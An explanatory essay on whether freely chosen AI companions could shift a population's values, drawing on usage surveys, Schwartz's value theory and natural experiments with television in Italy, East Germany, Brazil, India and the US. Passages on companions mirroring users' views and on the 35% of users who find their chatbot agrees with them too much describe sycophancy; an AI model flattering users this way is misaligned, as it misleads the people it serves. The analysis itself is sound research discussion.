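# Can personalised AI companions shift a population's values when people freely choose them?

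## What would it mean for AI companions to shift a population's values?

An AI companion is an AI system that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies build products for this purpose, such as Replika, which gives each user a persistent friend or partner, and Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play fictional, historical or invented characters. People who use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT the same way also count as companion users. Researchers often add a condition about time. For example, *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition that requires the system to have the social skills to keep up a long-term relationship.

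People ask whether AI companions shift values because of their possible long-term effects. One conversation can change someone's mind about something, but a companion is available every evening for years. It also adapts to each user, so two people who ask it the same question may get different answers. If enough people use companions, a society might end up caring about different things than it otherwise would have, even if nobody is forced to change.

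An AI companion's replies come from a language model, which computes each one from the text it receives. One person's conversations do not normally change the model, so developers personalise replies by changing that text. The app saves notes from earlier chats (the user's sister is ill, the user hates being lectured) or keeps the old chats in a searchable store. When a new message arrives, software selects what looks relevant and places it, together with the user's settings, ahead of the message. Even without stored notes, a model can infer a fair amount from how a person writes. Users can also adjust the companion by hand, though most do not. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey report from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 28% of American companion users had told their chatbot how to treat them, 19% had given it a name and 16% had customised its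 personality.

### How many people use one

Estimates of how many people use AI companions range from 4% to well over half, depending on the group surveyed and the question asked. In the newest large survey, the polling firm Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital questioned 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026 (Antipov, 2026, *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*). *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that a third had used AI as a companion, while 82% had used it to look things up. Almost half of the Australians who had an AI companion rated the relationship highly, compared with 12% of the Poles. A survey by the Christian youth organisation Young Life found a similar share of companion users, more than a third across 11 countries (Crossmap News, 2026, *Global study finds a third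 of young people have an AI companion*).

Elon University (2026) announced on 2 September that 27% of American adult internet users were AI companion users, based on interviews held in May. The survey counted anyone who, in the previous six months, had used a language model for at least one of seven purposes: companionship when lonely, romantic chat, discussing feelings, sharing experiences, personal advice, roleplay, or amusing themselves. Amusement alone was enough, so a person who had only asked ChatGPT for a limerick would be included. People who used models for amusement account for much of the 27%. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), which contains the survey's tables, puts entertainment at 66% of the group and loneliness at 20%.

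Twenty per cent of 27% is about 5% of internet-using adults, which mostly removes the disagreement with other pollsters. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 4% of US adults use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot*, a November 2025 poll, asked the even narrower question of whether people had ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with a chatbot, and 6% said yes. Elon's respondents were more willing to describe their AI in warm terms, but the 31% who called it a friend are still only about 8% of internet-using adults.

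The figures are all higher for young people. One in five American adults under 30 gets emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* summarises a Common Sense Media survey of Americans aged 13 to 17, in which 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% were regular users, meaning they used one a few times a month. *AI as Entertainment* (Kommers and Holtzman, 2026) points out that the most common reason these teenagers gave was again entertainment. It also cites a finding from the UK's AI Security Institute that 33% of 2,028 UK residents had turned to AI in the past year for companionship, emotional support or social interaction, the last of which is a broad category.

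Personal use of AI looks very small when measured by messages instead of people. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of over 1.1 million conversations in which 1.9% of ChatGPT messages discussed relationships or personal reflection. A survey can still find that many people use AI this way, because it counts someone who sends a hundred messages a week about spreadsheets and two about a failing marriage as a personal user, even though those two messages add very little to the message count.

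The choice of figure matters because the change in a population's average is roughly the share of people who use companions multiplied by the average change among those users. If users moved by half a point on some scale, the population would move by 0.02 points at 4% usage and by 0.17 at a third. Loneliness may not be the right filter, though, because people can discuss subjects close to their values with AI whether or not they are lonely. In the Elon survey, 26% of the companion group had used AI to explore their spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs, and 11% to explore whom or what to vote for. A reasonable guess is that 5% to 10% of American adults now use AI in a way that could plausibly affect their values, and perhaps two or three times that share of young people.

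### Values, and what a shift in them looks like

A belief is a view about facts, an attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of one particular thing, and values are goals that a person considers important across many situations. For example, a woman might get a job offer in another city just as her father is growing frail. She may believe that he could manage with a paid carer, and she may dislike care homes. She may also put looking after family above getting ahead, or the reverse. A companion that discusses the decision with her could affect any of these. If it convinces her that paid care is safe, it has changed a belief. If it changes her values, she will also weigh family against ambition differently in later decisions that don't involve her father, such as one about a promotion or a wedding. An observer can therefore learn very little about a person's values from a single decision.

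The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the best-known model of human values in 1992, using surveys from twenty countries. He arranged ten basic values in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for the people one is close to) and universalism (care for everyone, and for nature), which sits next to self-direction. Neighbouring values tend to be compatible because the same action often serves both, while values on opposite sides conflict. Self-direction and stimulation, which Schwartz grouped as openness to change, are opposite security, conformity and tradition. Achievement and power are opposite benevolence and universalism, and this is the conflict faced by the woman with the job offer.

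Nearly everyone thinks nearly all ten values are good, so people differ in how they rank them. Researchers typically describe a person who cares about, say, being successful, and ask respondents to rate on a six-point scale how much that person is like them. Because some people rate everything high, researchers then subtract each respondent's average across all the values from each of their ratings. Someone who gives achievement a 5 and averages 4 has an achievement priority of +1. These priorities sum to zero by construction, so nobody can raise one without lowering others, and the circle predicts which ones should fall. If companions made people prize self-direction more, then conformity, tradition and security should fall. If the losses were instead scattered at random around the circle, the rise would look more like noise or a changed attitude than a change in values.

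Priorities also change temporarily. If the woman spends an evening talking about her career, achievement may move up her list and return to its old place by the weekend. Distinguishing a temporary change from a lasting one takes repeated measurement over months or years, and no one has followed the values of companion users for that long. Hwang and colleagues tracked 110 users for four weeks to study how their perceptions of a chatbot developed.

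A population's average can stay the same even when everyone's values change. Suppose half the people score tradition at 2 and the other half at 4, for an average of 3. If companions all favour tradition slightly, everybody might rise by half a point, which moves the average to 3.5 and leaves the two halves as far apart as before. But companions may instead tend to reflect each user's own views back, which is called mirroring. The low half might then fall to 1 and the high half rise to 5, which doubles the gap between them but keeps the average at 3. Or the companions might all express the same moderate values to every user, a model lean, and draw both halves to 3, which removes the disagreement without moving the average. A researcher who compared only averages would report no effect in either of the last two cases. This was less of a concern with television, because everyone who watched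 a programme saw the same one, but personalisation makes the spread of values at least as important as the average.

### Why choice might protect people

An obvious reply is that people choose whether to use a companion and which one, and they can delete it. This reply is serious, but it combines three arguments that depend on different facts.

According to the selection argument, people avoid what would change them in ways they do not want. A devout person, for example, is unlikely to pick a companion that mocks religion. The argument requires people to see the change coming and care about it when they choose. Two thirds of Elon's companion users went to AI for entertainment, among other things, which does not suggest that many of them were checking for a moral influence. Cases where people freely take something up for one reason and then drift on a matter they had not been thinking about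 would damage the argument. It would be strengthened if the people most open to an influence turned out to avoid it, so that an effect found in a laboratory, where the audience is captive, shrinks or vanishes once people can do something else.

The exit argument is that even if people cannot foresee the influence, they can leave once they notice it and dislike it. But a change of a hundredth of a point a week is hard to notice, and people whose values have shifted will judge the shift by their new values, so they may well approve of it. Attachment could also make it hard to leave. In the Elon survey, 24% of companion users would miss talking to AI about personal matters a lot and 36% would not miss it at all, so many seem able to leave easily. About 35% thought their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much but still used it. This is weaker evidence against the exit argument than it looks,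 because they may have judged the fault worth tolerating, and because a survey of current users leaves out everyone who noticed something and quit. Stronger evidence would be people who recognise an influence, say they do not want it, and stay anyway, or changes that persist long after people have left.

The consent argument, by contrast, is that even if companions change people's values, no one has grounds to object, because a change someone reaches through free choices is their own, as when a student leaves home, makes new friends and comes back with new convictions. Measuring the size of the effect cannot refute this. Evidence about how the change happened can count against it, for instance if users did not know a system was expressing particular values to them, or if they reject the result when someone explains how they got there. A person who downloads a companion for comfort has agreed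 to be comforted, but it seems much less clear that they have agreed to a slow change in what they think a good life is, as the consent argument requires.

### Testing an influence that people may ignore

Evidence can support or undermine the claims about selection and exit, but comparing users with non-users is a poor way to get it. In Gallup's survey, young people with AI companions were lonelier than others, but Gault quotes the researchers as unable to tell whether loneliness had led them to the companions or the companions had affected their social lives. Similarly, if companion users were less traditional than their neighbours, the reason might be that less traditional people had signed up sooner.

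Random assignment avoids this problem. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The two groups were alike at the outset, apart from chance differences, so the researchers could attribute the fourteen-day group's lower loneliness to the abstention. But two weeks is a short time for values to change, and no one is going to run a ten-year experiment that assigns half a country to use companions.

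A natural experiment uses an accident of history or geography in place of random assignment by a researcher. Television provided some good examples, where a hill blocked the signal or a broadcaster reached one valley five years before the next, for reasons unrelated to what the residents cared about. Researchers can then compare the places, but they have to show that these were similar before the signal arrived and were not already diverging.

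The comparison includes everyone in the valley with the signal, even people who never bought a set or who watched only football. It therefore measures the effect of access, which is the average change from making something available to people who are free to ignore it (statisticians say "intention to treat"). If 40% of residents watch, and watching moves viewers by 5 points on some scale, the effect of access is 0.4 × 5, or 2 points. Researchers sometimes divide the 2 points by 0.4 to recover the effect on viewers. This is valid only if the signal had no effect on people who didn't watch, which may not hold because viewers talk to their neighbours.

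The undivided 2 points is the more useful number for a question about populations because it already reflects people's freedom to refuse. It is the effect that remained after those who foresaw an unwelcome influence stayed away and those who noticed one switched off. If selection and exit worked perfectly, access would either have no effect on values or shift them only in directions that viewers welcomed. An effect in a direction that nobody had sought would mean that both had partly failed, but the consent argument would still hold.

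Like those residents, companion users have been offered something they are free to ignore. But a television programme does not answer viewers or remember them, so the one-sided bond that viewers form with a presenter may be a weak guide to a bond with software that replies. There is also no good natural experiment on companions yet. Chatbots reached most of the connected world at nearly the same time, which leaves no region without access for comparison. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of American adults do not use chatbots, but these people cannot serve as that comparison, because they had access and six in ten of them give lack of interest as a major reason for not using it.

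## Did light entertainment change how people voted?

In 1985 about half of Italians could get a good signal from the three television channels owned by Silvio Berlusconi, then a businessman outside politics. By 1990 nearly all of them could. Berlusconi founded a party, Forza Italia, at the end of 1993, and his coalition won the election the following spring. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, compared places that received the channels early with those that received them late. Forza Italia's vote share was about 1 percentage point higher in the places that received them early.

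The one-point effect is small, but the channels had shown almost nothing political, and people watched them for enjoyment. If a few extra years of such viewing could affect votes decades later, companions that people use for fun could plausibly have political effects too. Effects on values are harder to establish, since a person can vote for a new party without any change in values.

### Three channels of entertainment and films

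Italian law banned private television until 1976 and then allowed it only locally. Berlusconi got round this from 1980 by having formally independent local stations show the same programmes at the same time. He bought two rival networks between 1982 and 1984, and the company that held the three channels later became Mediaset. When judges ordered its transmitters confiscated in October 1984, the government of Bettino Craxi, Berlusconi's political sponsor, lifted the restrictions by decree. Mediaset then grew from 1,710 transmitters in 1985 to 3,800 in 1987, when its signal reached 87% of the population.

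Durante and colleagues checked newspaper listings for the first week of every month from 1983 to 1987 to see what the channels showed. Light entertainment filled 63% of Mediaset's airtime and films another 27%, with hardly any news or educational programmes. The state broadcaster RAI, which almost everyone could already receive, gave 34% of its airtime to news and 22% to education. Mediaset had no newscasts until 1991, by which time the whole country had the channels. The places that received Mediaset early therefore got extra years of its entertainment but not of its news.

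This bears directly on the selection argument, because someone who switched on a Mediaset show in 1984 could not have considered its effect on their support for Forza Italia, a party that did not exist for another nine years. People who use an AI companion for amusement may also be unable to consider how it will affect their values.

### Towns on either side of a ridge

Mediaset reached larger and richer towns first, so a simple comparison of early and late towns would mislead. The researchers used Italy's hills to get around this. They obtained the location, height, power and frequency of every transmitter Mediaset operated in 1985, and used engineering software to calculate the signal strength in each of about 8,100 municipalities, first with the hills and then without them. The signal without hills reflects where the transmitters stood and how powerful they were. If two towns have the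 same signal without hills, any difference between their signals with hills comes from the terrain. For example, a ridge might shield one of two towns that are equally far from the same mast.

For each election, they estimated an equation of this form:

vote share = β × actual signal + γ × signal without hills + town characteristics + area effects + error

The town characteristics include altitude, ruggedness, surface area, income and education. The area effects restrict the comparison to towns in the same electoral district and the same local labour market. The remaining variation in the signal is due to the particular shape of the hills, and β measures the effect of access.

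In 1994, a signal one standard deviation stronger raised Forza Italia's vote share by 0.85 percentage points (standard error 0.23). Without any controls, the estimate was 2.85 points. Nearly all of the drop came from comparing towns only with others in the same area, so about two thirds of the raw gap was probably due to other differences between areas.

There are good reasons to think the rest was due to television. With the controls in place, signal strength in 1985 did not predict the vote for the main parties in any of the five elections from 1976 to 1992. It still predicted income and education, which is a concern even though the equation adjusts for both. But the researchers also compared pairs of neighbouring towns where only one had good reception, though both would have had almost the same signal if there were no hills. In the most closely matched pairs, the differences in income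 and education disappeared, and the effect on the vote was 0.83 points. It was 0.88 among towns of under 10,000 people, which were too small for a broadcaster to go out of its way to reach.

The effect stayed between 0.7 and 1.0 points in all five elections up to 2008. This is surprising because the late towns were never without Mediaset for long. By 1990 the early ones had had it for about seven years on average and the late ones for about four, so the comparison picks up roughly three additional years of access. (On the researchers' own extrapolation, Forza Italia's total gain from Mediaset's first decade would be about 1.5 points.)

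In 2013 Forza Italia's advantage in the early towns fell to 0.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same towns gave 0.5 points more to the Five Star Movement, a new party. Italians generally saw it as leaning left, whereas Berlusconi had always courted the centre-right, but both parties attacked professional politicians in simple language. The American Economic Association's *Entertainment and the rise of populism* (2019), a summary for general readers, describes heavy viewers as drifting from one party to the other. The evidence doesn't establish this, because vote shares for whole towns cannot show that any individual switched. The Five Star estimate is also less certain than the others, since its standard error is about half the size of the estimate.

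### Why the effect lasted

To find out whose votes had changed, the researchers used the Italian National Election Study, which surveys 2,000 to 3,000 people around each election and records where they live. A signal one standard deviation stronger raised the probability of voting for Forza Italia by 7.8 percentage points among people who had been under 10 in 1985, and by 9.8 points among those who had been 55 or over. It had no significant effect on people between those ages.

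Durante and colleagues attribute this to viewing time, since heavy viewing was most common among children and retired people. Their figures fit that explanation only loosely. In a 1983 survey, people aged 10 to 24 watched 3.1 hours a day and those aged 55 or over watched 3.0, yet the younger group's votes show no clear effect. Either something else about age matters or the estimates for separate age groups are noisy.

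The age estimates also look too large. Multiplying them by each group's share of the electorate gives Forza Italia a gain of about 2.3 points in 1994, compared with the 0.85 points in the actual election results. One likely reason is that the survey analysis compares people across whole provinces. These are several times larger than the areas in the town analysis, so other differences between places could affect the estimates more. The survey also recorded where people lived when they answered it, and someone who was six in 1985 may have grown up somewhere else. I trust the age pattern more than the size of the estimates.

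The age pattern also helps to explain why the effect lasted. In 1994 only the oldest of the children had reached voting age, and they made up 3% of the electorate, while people who had been 55 or over in 1985 made up 21%. The researchers estimate that the older group accounted for about nine tenths of that year's effect. By 2006 many of them had died, and the younger group accounted for more than half. One group of affected voters gradually replaced the other, so the steady 1-point effect over five elections does not mean that the same people stayed changed for fourteen years. The two groups had probably changed for different reasons.

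The older viewers seem to have become attached to the channels. Once Mediaset had newscasts, these viewers were 17 percentage points more likely to get their news mainly from Mediaset if their early signal had been one standard deviation stronger. The newscasts heavily favoured Berlusconi, and studies of Fox News in the United States have found that partisan news can move votes. Entertainment may therefore have influenced the voters behind most of the 1994 result by giving them a habit of watching channels that later carried partisan news, rather than by changing their political outlook directly. They could have gone back to RAI for their news, which counts somewhat against the exit argument, although viewers who trusted the newscasts may not have noticed any influence to escape.

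The AI companion that someone jokes with can also answer their questions about an election, so no separate news programme is necessary. Some of the companion users in Elon University's survey had used AI to answer such questions.

For the children, Durante and colleagues propose instead that entertainment left them with weaker skills and less interest in public life. In a 2012 test of adults, those who had been under 10 in 1985 scored 17 points lower in numeracy and 13 points lower in literacy, on a scale from 0 to 500, for each standard deviation of signal. These effects are large, about a quarter and a fifth of a standard deviation, but the test covered only 4,598 Italians of all ages, and the literacy result is not significant at the usual 5% level.

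Military records provide a much larger sample. Italian men had to take a psychological test at about 18, and the researchers obtained the scores of 1.36 million men born between 1973 and 1978. A stronger early signal lowered the average score by only 0.02 to 0.05 points on a seven-point scale. The effect was larger among the lowest scorers, and the share who scored too low to serve rose by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points from an average of 2.4%. The harm was probably real but small for most people.

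The differences in civic life were larger. For each standard deviation of signal, people who had been under 10 were 15 points less likely to be interested in politics and about 10 points less likely to belong to a voluntary association. In census data, early access was also linked to fewer associations per head in 1991 and 2001, though not in 1981.

Less educated and less engaged Italians were more likely to vote for Forza Italia, and later for Five Star. The researchers analysed 34 party manifestos and 55 hours of television appearances, and found that Forza Italia's manifestos were more readable than other parties' and that Berlusconi used more everyday words than other politicians. Durante told the American Economic Association that television had popularised this kind of language and so made people more receptive to populist parties. This is plausible, but nobody has followed the same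 people over time to see whether those who watched as children developed weaker skills and then voted for Berlusconi.

### Did Italians' values change?

The election surveys contain no measure of values like Schwartz's, but they include questions about attitudes. Respondents with a signal one standard deviation stronger were 6 percentage points more likely to agree that politicians only want your vote and 4 points more likely to agree that immigrants steal jobs. Their answers did not differ significantly on abortion, equal rights for same-sex couples or the recognition of unmarried couples. If Mediaset had changed how much Italians cared about tradition, the answers to those last three questions should have differed. The margins of error are about 4 points either way, so the surveys could have missed a small shift.

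Early access did not clearly improve people's opinion of Berlusconi either. Durante and colleagues suggest that viewers were judging politicians through "a different system of values". But they did not measure values, and their results can be explained without a change in them. People who distrust politicians, follow politics less and like plain speech could move to Forza Italia and then to Five Star while wanting the same things from life as before. The fall in association membership comes closest to showing a change in values, because people who care less about their community are less likely to join associations, but time spent at home watching films could also explain it.

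The study cannot separate those two possibilities. Access to Mediaset changed both what people watched and what they gave up to watch it, whether that was RAI's news, a book or an evening at the local party branch. The researchers also had no figures for who watched Mediaset in the early 1980s, so they could not check whether the people whose votes changed were the ones watching. The effect of access combines the effects of what people watched, what they gave up and any influence viewers had on their neighbours.

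Displacement matters for companions because it does not depend on what the companion says. Someone who spends an hour with a chatbot has an hour less for things like union meetings, even if the chatbot encourages them to go. The Italian results on civic life are a reason to take this seriously, but they are a poor guide to the size of any effect because chatting is more active than watching television.

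### West German television in East Germany

A second natural experiment shows that guessing a medium's influence from its content can be badly wrong. Most East Germans could watch West German television, which carried uncensored news and showed a much richer society. Many scholars assumed that these broadcasts had weakened support for the communist regime. Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, tested this assumption using the Dresden district, where hills and distance from the western transmitters limited reception.

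Kern and Hainmueller used a formerly secret survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, from the winter of 1988–89. In the Dresden district, 64% never watched West German television, compared with 2% in the seven other districts surveyed. Viewers and non-viewers supported the regime almost equally, but people who disliked the regime may have been keener to watch, which would hide any increase in support caused by watching. Kern and Hainmueller therefore compared Dresden with the other districts. They divided the difference in support by the difference in viewing to estimate the effect on people who watched only because they could get a signal.

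Watching made these people more supportive of the regime. On a four-point scale, it raised their agreement that they were convinced of the Marxist-Leninist worldview by about 0.2 points, that they felt attached to East Germany by 0.26, and that those in power acted in line with their views by 0.19. These changes are modest, since a full point is the distance between "largely agree" and "fully agree", but most people had expected the opposite effect.

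Kern and Hainmueller's explanation is that life in East Germany was dull, and western entertainment made it more bearable. Viewers' satisfaction with their leisure options rose by 0.4 on a five-point scale. There was weaker evidence that seeing western unemployment and crime had put viewers off West Germany. Their attachment to it fell by 0.17, but the drop was not statistically significant.

Applications to emigrate fit the same pattern. In the Dresden district, counties with no western signal had 6.03 applications per 1,000 residents a year, compared with 2.82 in counties with at least partial reception. In the town of Weissenberg, where residents had put up an illegal satellite dish, local officials reported that people were more content and had withdrawn all their applications to leave. The officials were pleading to keep the dish, so they had a reason to exaggerate.

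The main weakness is that the comparison depends heavily on one district, Dresden. Anything else that made young people there unhappy with the regime would look like an effect of television. Dresden did resemble the other districts in housing, consumer spending and its votes in 1946, and the researchers found a similar result using 167 people from Greifswald, a northern town with almost no western reception. Respondents may also have hidden their real opinions, but this would bias the result only if viewers and non-viewers hid them to different degrees. Kern later compared matched counties with and without West German television and found no evidence that it had helped the 1989 protests spread, according to the political science blog The Monkey Cage (2011).

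Agreeing with a whole worldview is closer to holding a value than voting is. Still, if Kern and Hainmueller are right about the cause, viewers had mostly become more content, and more contented people may put up with a government without sharing its goals. Comfort is also one of the main things that companions offer. A companion that never discussed politics could make a lonely or frustrated person more willing to accept their situation, and an audit of its political opinions would not detect this.

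### American reality television

Kim's *Entertaining Beliefs in Economic Mobility* studied television with a clearer message. Shows such as *Shark Tank* and *America's Got Talent* follow ordinary people who work hard and win money or a career. Kim asked whether these shows help explain why so many Americans still believe that anyone can get ahead, even though children have become less likely to earn more than their parents.

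Kim randomly assigned 763 people online and 203 in a truck fitted out as a mobile laboratory to watch a clip of less than five minutes, either from one of these shows or about training an aggressive dog. Participants then rated their agreement with four statements, including one that anyone who works hard has a fair chance to succeed. The success stories raised belief in economic mobility by 5.5 points out of 100 online and 6.8 points in the truck.

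In the online experiment, belief rose by 15 points among Republicans but by only 1 point among Democrats, which was not significant. Participants got their clip at random, whatever their politics, yet the clips still moved the two groups apart. The truck sample was too small to show whether this happened there as well. The online result suggests that even an AI companion that treated all its users identically could increase disagreement between them.

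These experiments are the least like everyday media use, because participants watched what Kim gave them and answered questions immediately. Kim did not test how long the effect lasted. In a separate national survey of 3,004 people, those who regularly watched six or more such shows scored 4 points higher on belief in mobility than those who watched none, after adjusting for income, party and many other characteristics. This difference is consistent with a lasting effect, but people who already believe in hard work may simply enjoy the shows more.

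Kim's main result is a change in belief, because whether poor people can get rich is a question of fact. In supplementary experiments, the shows also changed attitudes, reducing support for redistribution and making people more tolerant of inequality. Both changes could follow from the belief alone, since someone who cares about fairness as much as before will object less to inequality if they think everyone has a fair chance.

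*The American Viewer* (Kim and Patterson, 2024) also studied votes. Donald Trump hosted *The Apprentice*, in which contestants competed to run one of his companies, for eleven years before running for president. The show was available nationally, so Kim and Patterson could not use differences in reception caused by hills. Instead, they used the fact that viewers in the early 2000s tended to leave the television on the same channel. *The Apprentice* followed the popular sitcoms *Joey* and *Will & Grace*, so it gained extra viewers in counties where many people watched those shows.

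Using this variation, they estimated that a one standard deviation increase in the show's ratings in 2004–05 raised Trump's share of the 2016 Republican primary vote by about 1 point. This is less convincing than the Italian result because counties that liked the sitcoms may have differed in other ways. *Will & Grace*, for instance, had gay main characters, so its audience may have had distinctive politics. Kim and Patterson adjusted for factors including religion, the share of same-sex couples and the 2012 vote, but taste in sitcoms is still less random than the terrain that affected TV reception in Italy.

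They also analysed a survey of 916 white voters from October 2016. People who said they had watched every season were 28 points more likely to support Trump than people who had never watched, and supporters who were regular viewers more often mentioned his personality or business background. But only 40 people said they had watched every season, and Trump's supporters may have been more inclined to say so. At most, this is evidence that viewers changed their attitude to Trump, not their values.

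The show had no detectable effect on the general election. Kim and Patterson suggest that entertainment matters more when voters cannot rely on party labels, as in a primary where all the candidates are Republicans. If the same applies to AI companions, they would have more influence over a user's choice between two unfamiliar candidates than over lifelong party loyalty.

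## Did television change what people wanted from family life and work?

Decisions about how many children to have, whether to stay married and what to spend money on reflect people's values more closely than votes do. Economists have looked for television's effect on all three, mostly with natural experiments like the Italian one.

### Brazilian soap operas and smaller families

At the birth rates of 1970, a Brazilian woman would have had 5.8 children over her lifetime. By 1991 the figure was 2.9. China's birth rate fell about as sharply because of government policy, but Brazil had no such policy, and for a time even banned advertising contraceptives. In *Soap operas and fertility* (working paper 2008, journal article 2012), La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea tested whether Brazil's soap operas, called novelas, had contributed to the country's fall in births.

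One network, Rede Globo, made nearly all the novelas, and 60 to 80 million people watched a typical one. In the 115 novelas from 1965 to 1999 that the researchers examined, 72% of leading female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one. Some of the writers opposed the military government and used their plots to criticise traditional values and machismo. But the small families also had a practical purpose, because a story about four or five families becomes unmanageable if each is large. The novelas did not openly discuss family planning, so part of their message may have been a side effect of keeping the stories manageable. An AI companion could acquire a bias in the same way, from choices its developers made for other reasons.

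Globo's signal reached 4 of Brazil's 3,659 census areas in 1970, 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. Governments gave out broadcasting licences largely as political favours, which have no obvious connection with birth rates. However, the most developed areas tended to get the signal first, and women there already had fewer children. La Ferrara and colleagues therefore estimated an equation of this form:

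average births per woman = β × Globo signal + area characteristics + area effect + year effect + error

The area effect controls for anything permanent about a place, and the year effect controls for the national decline. β therefore measures the difference between the change in areas that gained the signal and the change over the same years in areas that did not. With only the year effects included, women in areas with Globo had 0.29 fewer children on average. Adding the area effects reduced the gap to 0.024, so more than 90% of it came from lasting differences between places.

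The average effect of 0.024 children is small partly because it includes many women who had finished having children before Globo arrived. Births in each year are a better guide. The researchers used a 5% sample of the 1991 census and worked out when each woman had given birth from the ages of the children living with her. The Globo signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.6 percentage points, or 6% of the average, which is about the effect of two more years of schooling. If the effect stayed constant for twenty years, there would be about one fewer child for every eight women.

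The effect on births was not significant among women under 25. The chance of a birth fell by 8% among women aged 25 to 34 and by 11% among those aged 35 to 44, which suggests that women stopped having children earlier rather than starting later. The effect was larger in poorer and less educated households.

The best evidence that Globo caused the fall in births comes from a later draft, in which La Ferrara and colleagues tracked births from ten years before the signal arrived to ten years after. Births began to fall relative to other areas only after the signal arrived. If modernisation alone had caused the fall, it should have started sooner.

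Some evidence also suggests that the novelas themselves mattered, not just television. Parents in areas with Globo were more likely to name children after characters in that year's novelas. Births fell more among women close in age to the heroines, and more in the years after novelas about people rising in society. A rival network, SBT, showed programmes imported from Mexico and the United States, and its arrival had no significant effect on births. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of SBT's viewers probably already had Globo. Still, if people respond most to stories that resemble their own lives, personalisation could give AI companions an advantage that broadcasters lacked.

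The census did not record what women wanted, so the study cannot show that their values changed. La Ferrara and colleagues describe a focus group in which women used pictures to portray the families they saw on television and ordinary families. The television families were small, rich and happy, while the ordinary ones were poor and had more children. A woman who came to believe that small families end up richer might have fewer children while caring about family as much as before.

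Alberto Chong and La Ferrara (2009) applied the same method to marriage in *Television and Divorce*, using the censuses of 1970, 1980 and 1991. According to the Inter-American Development Bank, where Chong worked, the share of women aged 15 to 49 who were separated or divorced was 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points higher where Globo was available, or one or two more women in a thousand. The effect was stronger in small areas, where the signal reached more of the population. Novelas may have made some of these women less attached to marriage as an institution, but others may already have wanted to leave and found it easier to imagine doing so.

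### Cable television in Indian villages

Unlike the Brazilian study, *The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2007; journal version 2009) had the same women's answers to questions about their attitudes in successive years. The survey covered 2,700 households in 180 Indian villages in 2001, 2002 and 2003, and cable television arrived in 21 of the villages during that time. Local entrepreneurs usually bought a satellite dish and charged their neighbours for a connection. The most popular programmes included soap operas about wealthy city families, in which women ran businesses and handled money.

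After cable arrived, women said it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife in fewer situations, reported more autonomy and were less likely to want their next child to be a boy. Fertility fell, and more girls enrolled in school. The gap between rural and urban attitudes shrank by 45% to 70% within two years. These effects are very large, given that the villages had had cable for only six or seven months on average when the interviewers returned. Villages that were about to get cable had not already been changing faster than the others, which counts against the idea that growing prosperity brought both cable and new attitudes.

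Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reanalysed the data and reproduced most of the results. They also found that Jensen and Oster had misdescribed one of the six questions about beating. Interviewers had asked about a wife who misused household money, not one whose parents had failed to provide the expected jewellery or money. The answers to this question had changed more than any others. Without it, the effect on tolerance of beating was smaller and only marginally significant.

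Berk Özler, an economist at the World Bank, thought an earlier version of this criticism unfair. Özler's World Bank article, *How scientific are scientific replications?*, quotes Jensen and Oster's reply that only one of 18 ways of constructing the measure made the effect insignificant. Özler also objected that the replicators had run more than 50 subgroup tests, some of which would look interesting by chance. These are good points, and it seems likely that women's answers about beating did change overall.

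The nature of the change is much less clear. When Iversen and Palmer-Jones counted only women who rejected beating in every situation, cable had no effect. Women may have stopped accepting one or two justifications for beating without rejecting it altogether. Since a value applies across situations, this looks more like a change in particular attitudes. Iversen and Palmer-Jones also found no effect on women with no education, who made up 54% of the sample, whereas the Brazilian effect was strongest among the less educated. The Indian study is a weak basis for choosing between the two patterns because only 21 villages gained cable.

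The study also provides little evidence about what women wanted from work. Its autonomy questions covered decisions about healthcare and large purchases, having money of one's own, and needing permission to go to the market or see friends. A woman could gain autonomy in all these areas without changing her ambitions for a job.

### Advertisements for goods nobody could buy

The West German channels that reached East Germany also carried advertisements, but viewers there could not buy the products until the country reunified in 1990. Bursztyn and Cantoni (2016), in *A Tear in the Iron Curtain*, used this to test whether years of advertising had changed what people wanted. They relied on the same gaps in reception as Kern and Hainmueller, but calculated signal strength for every municipality. They used a 1993 survey of spending by 9,305 East German households, 1,270 of them in areas without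 the signal.

Households in areas with the signal spent 1.5% more on a category of goods for each extra minute of daily advertising that category had received in the 1980s. The advertisers were targeting West Germans, so they cannot have chosen what to promote based on East German tastes. Shops were equally common in areas with and without the signal, so differences in supply are unlikely to explain the higher spending.

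Total spending and saving did not differ significantly, so decades of advertising seem to have changed what East Germans bought without making them want to buy more. Putting material comfort above other things could be a value, unlike a taste for particular products, but people who had come to do so would probably have spent more overall.

By 1998 the difference in spending had disappeared. Former viewers may have lost their preferences as they tried the products. Or the rest of East Germany, which had also been able to watch the western channels since 1990, may have caught up. Bursztyn and Cantoni could not distinguish these explanations because the survey questioned different households each time. A similar problem would arise with AI companions, since comparing groups would not reveal an effect that had spread to everyone.

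### The dispute over *16 and Pregnant*

In June 2009 the American channel MTV began showing *16 and Pregnant*, a reality series that followed teenagers through the last months of pregnancy and the first months of motherhood. Kearney and Levine (2014), in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, estimated that the show reduced teenage births by 4.3% over the next eighteen months, which would be about a quarter of the national decline in that period. They also found that Google searches and Twitter posts about birth control increased.

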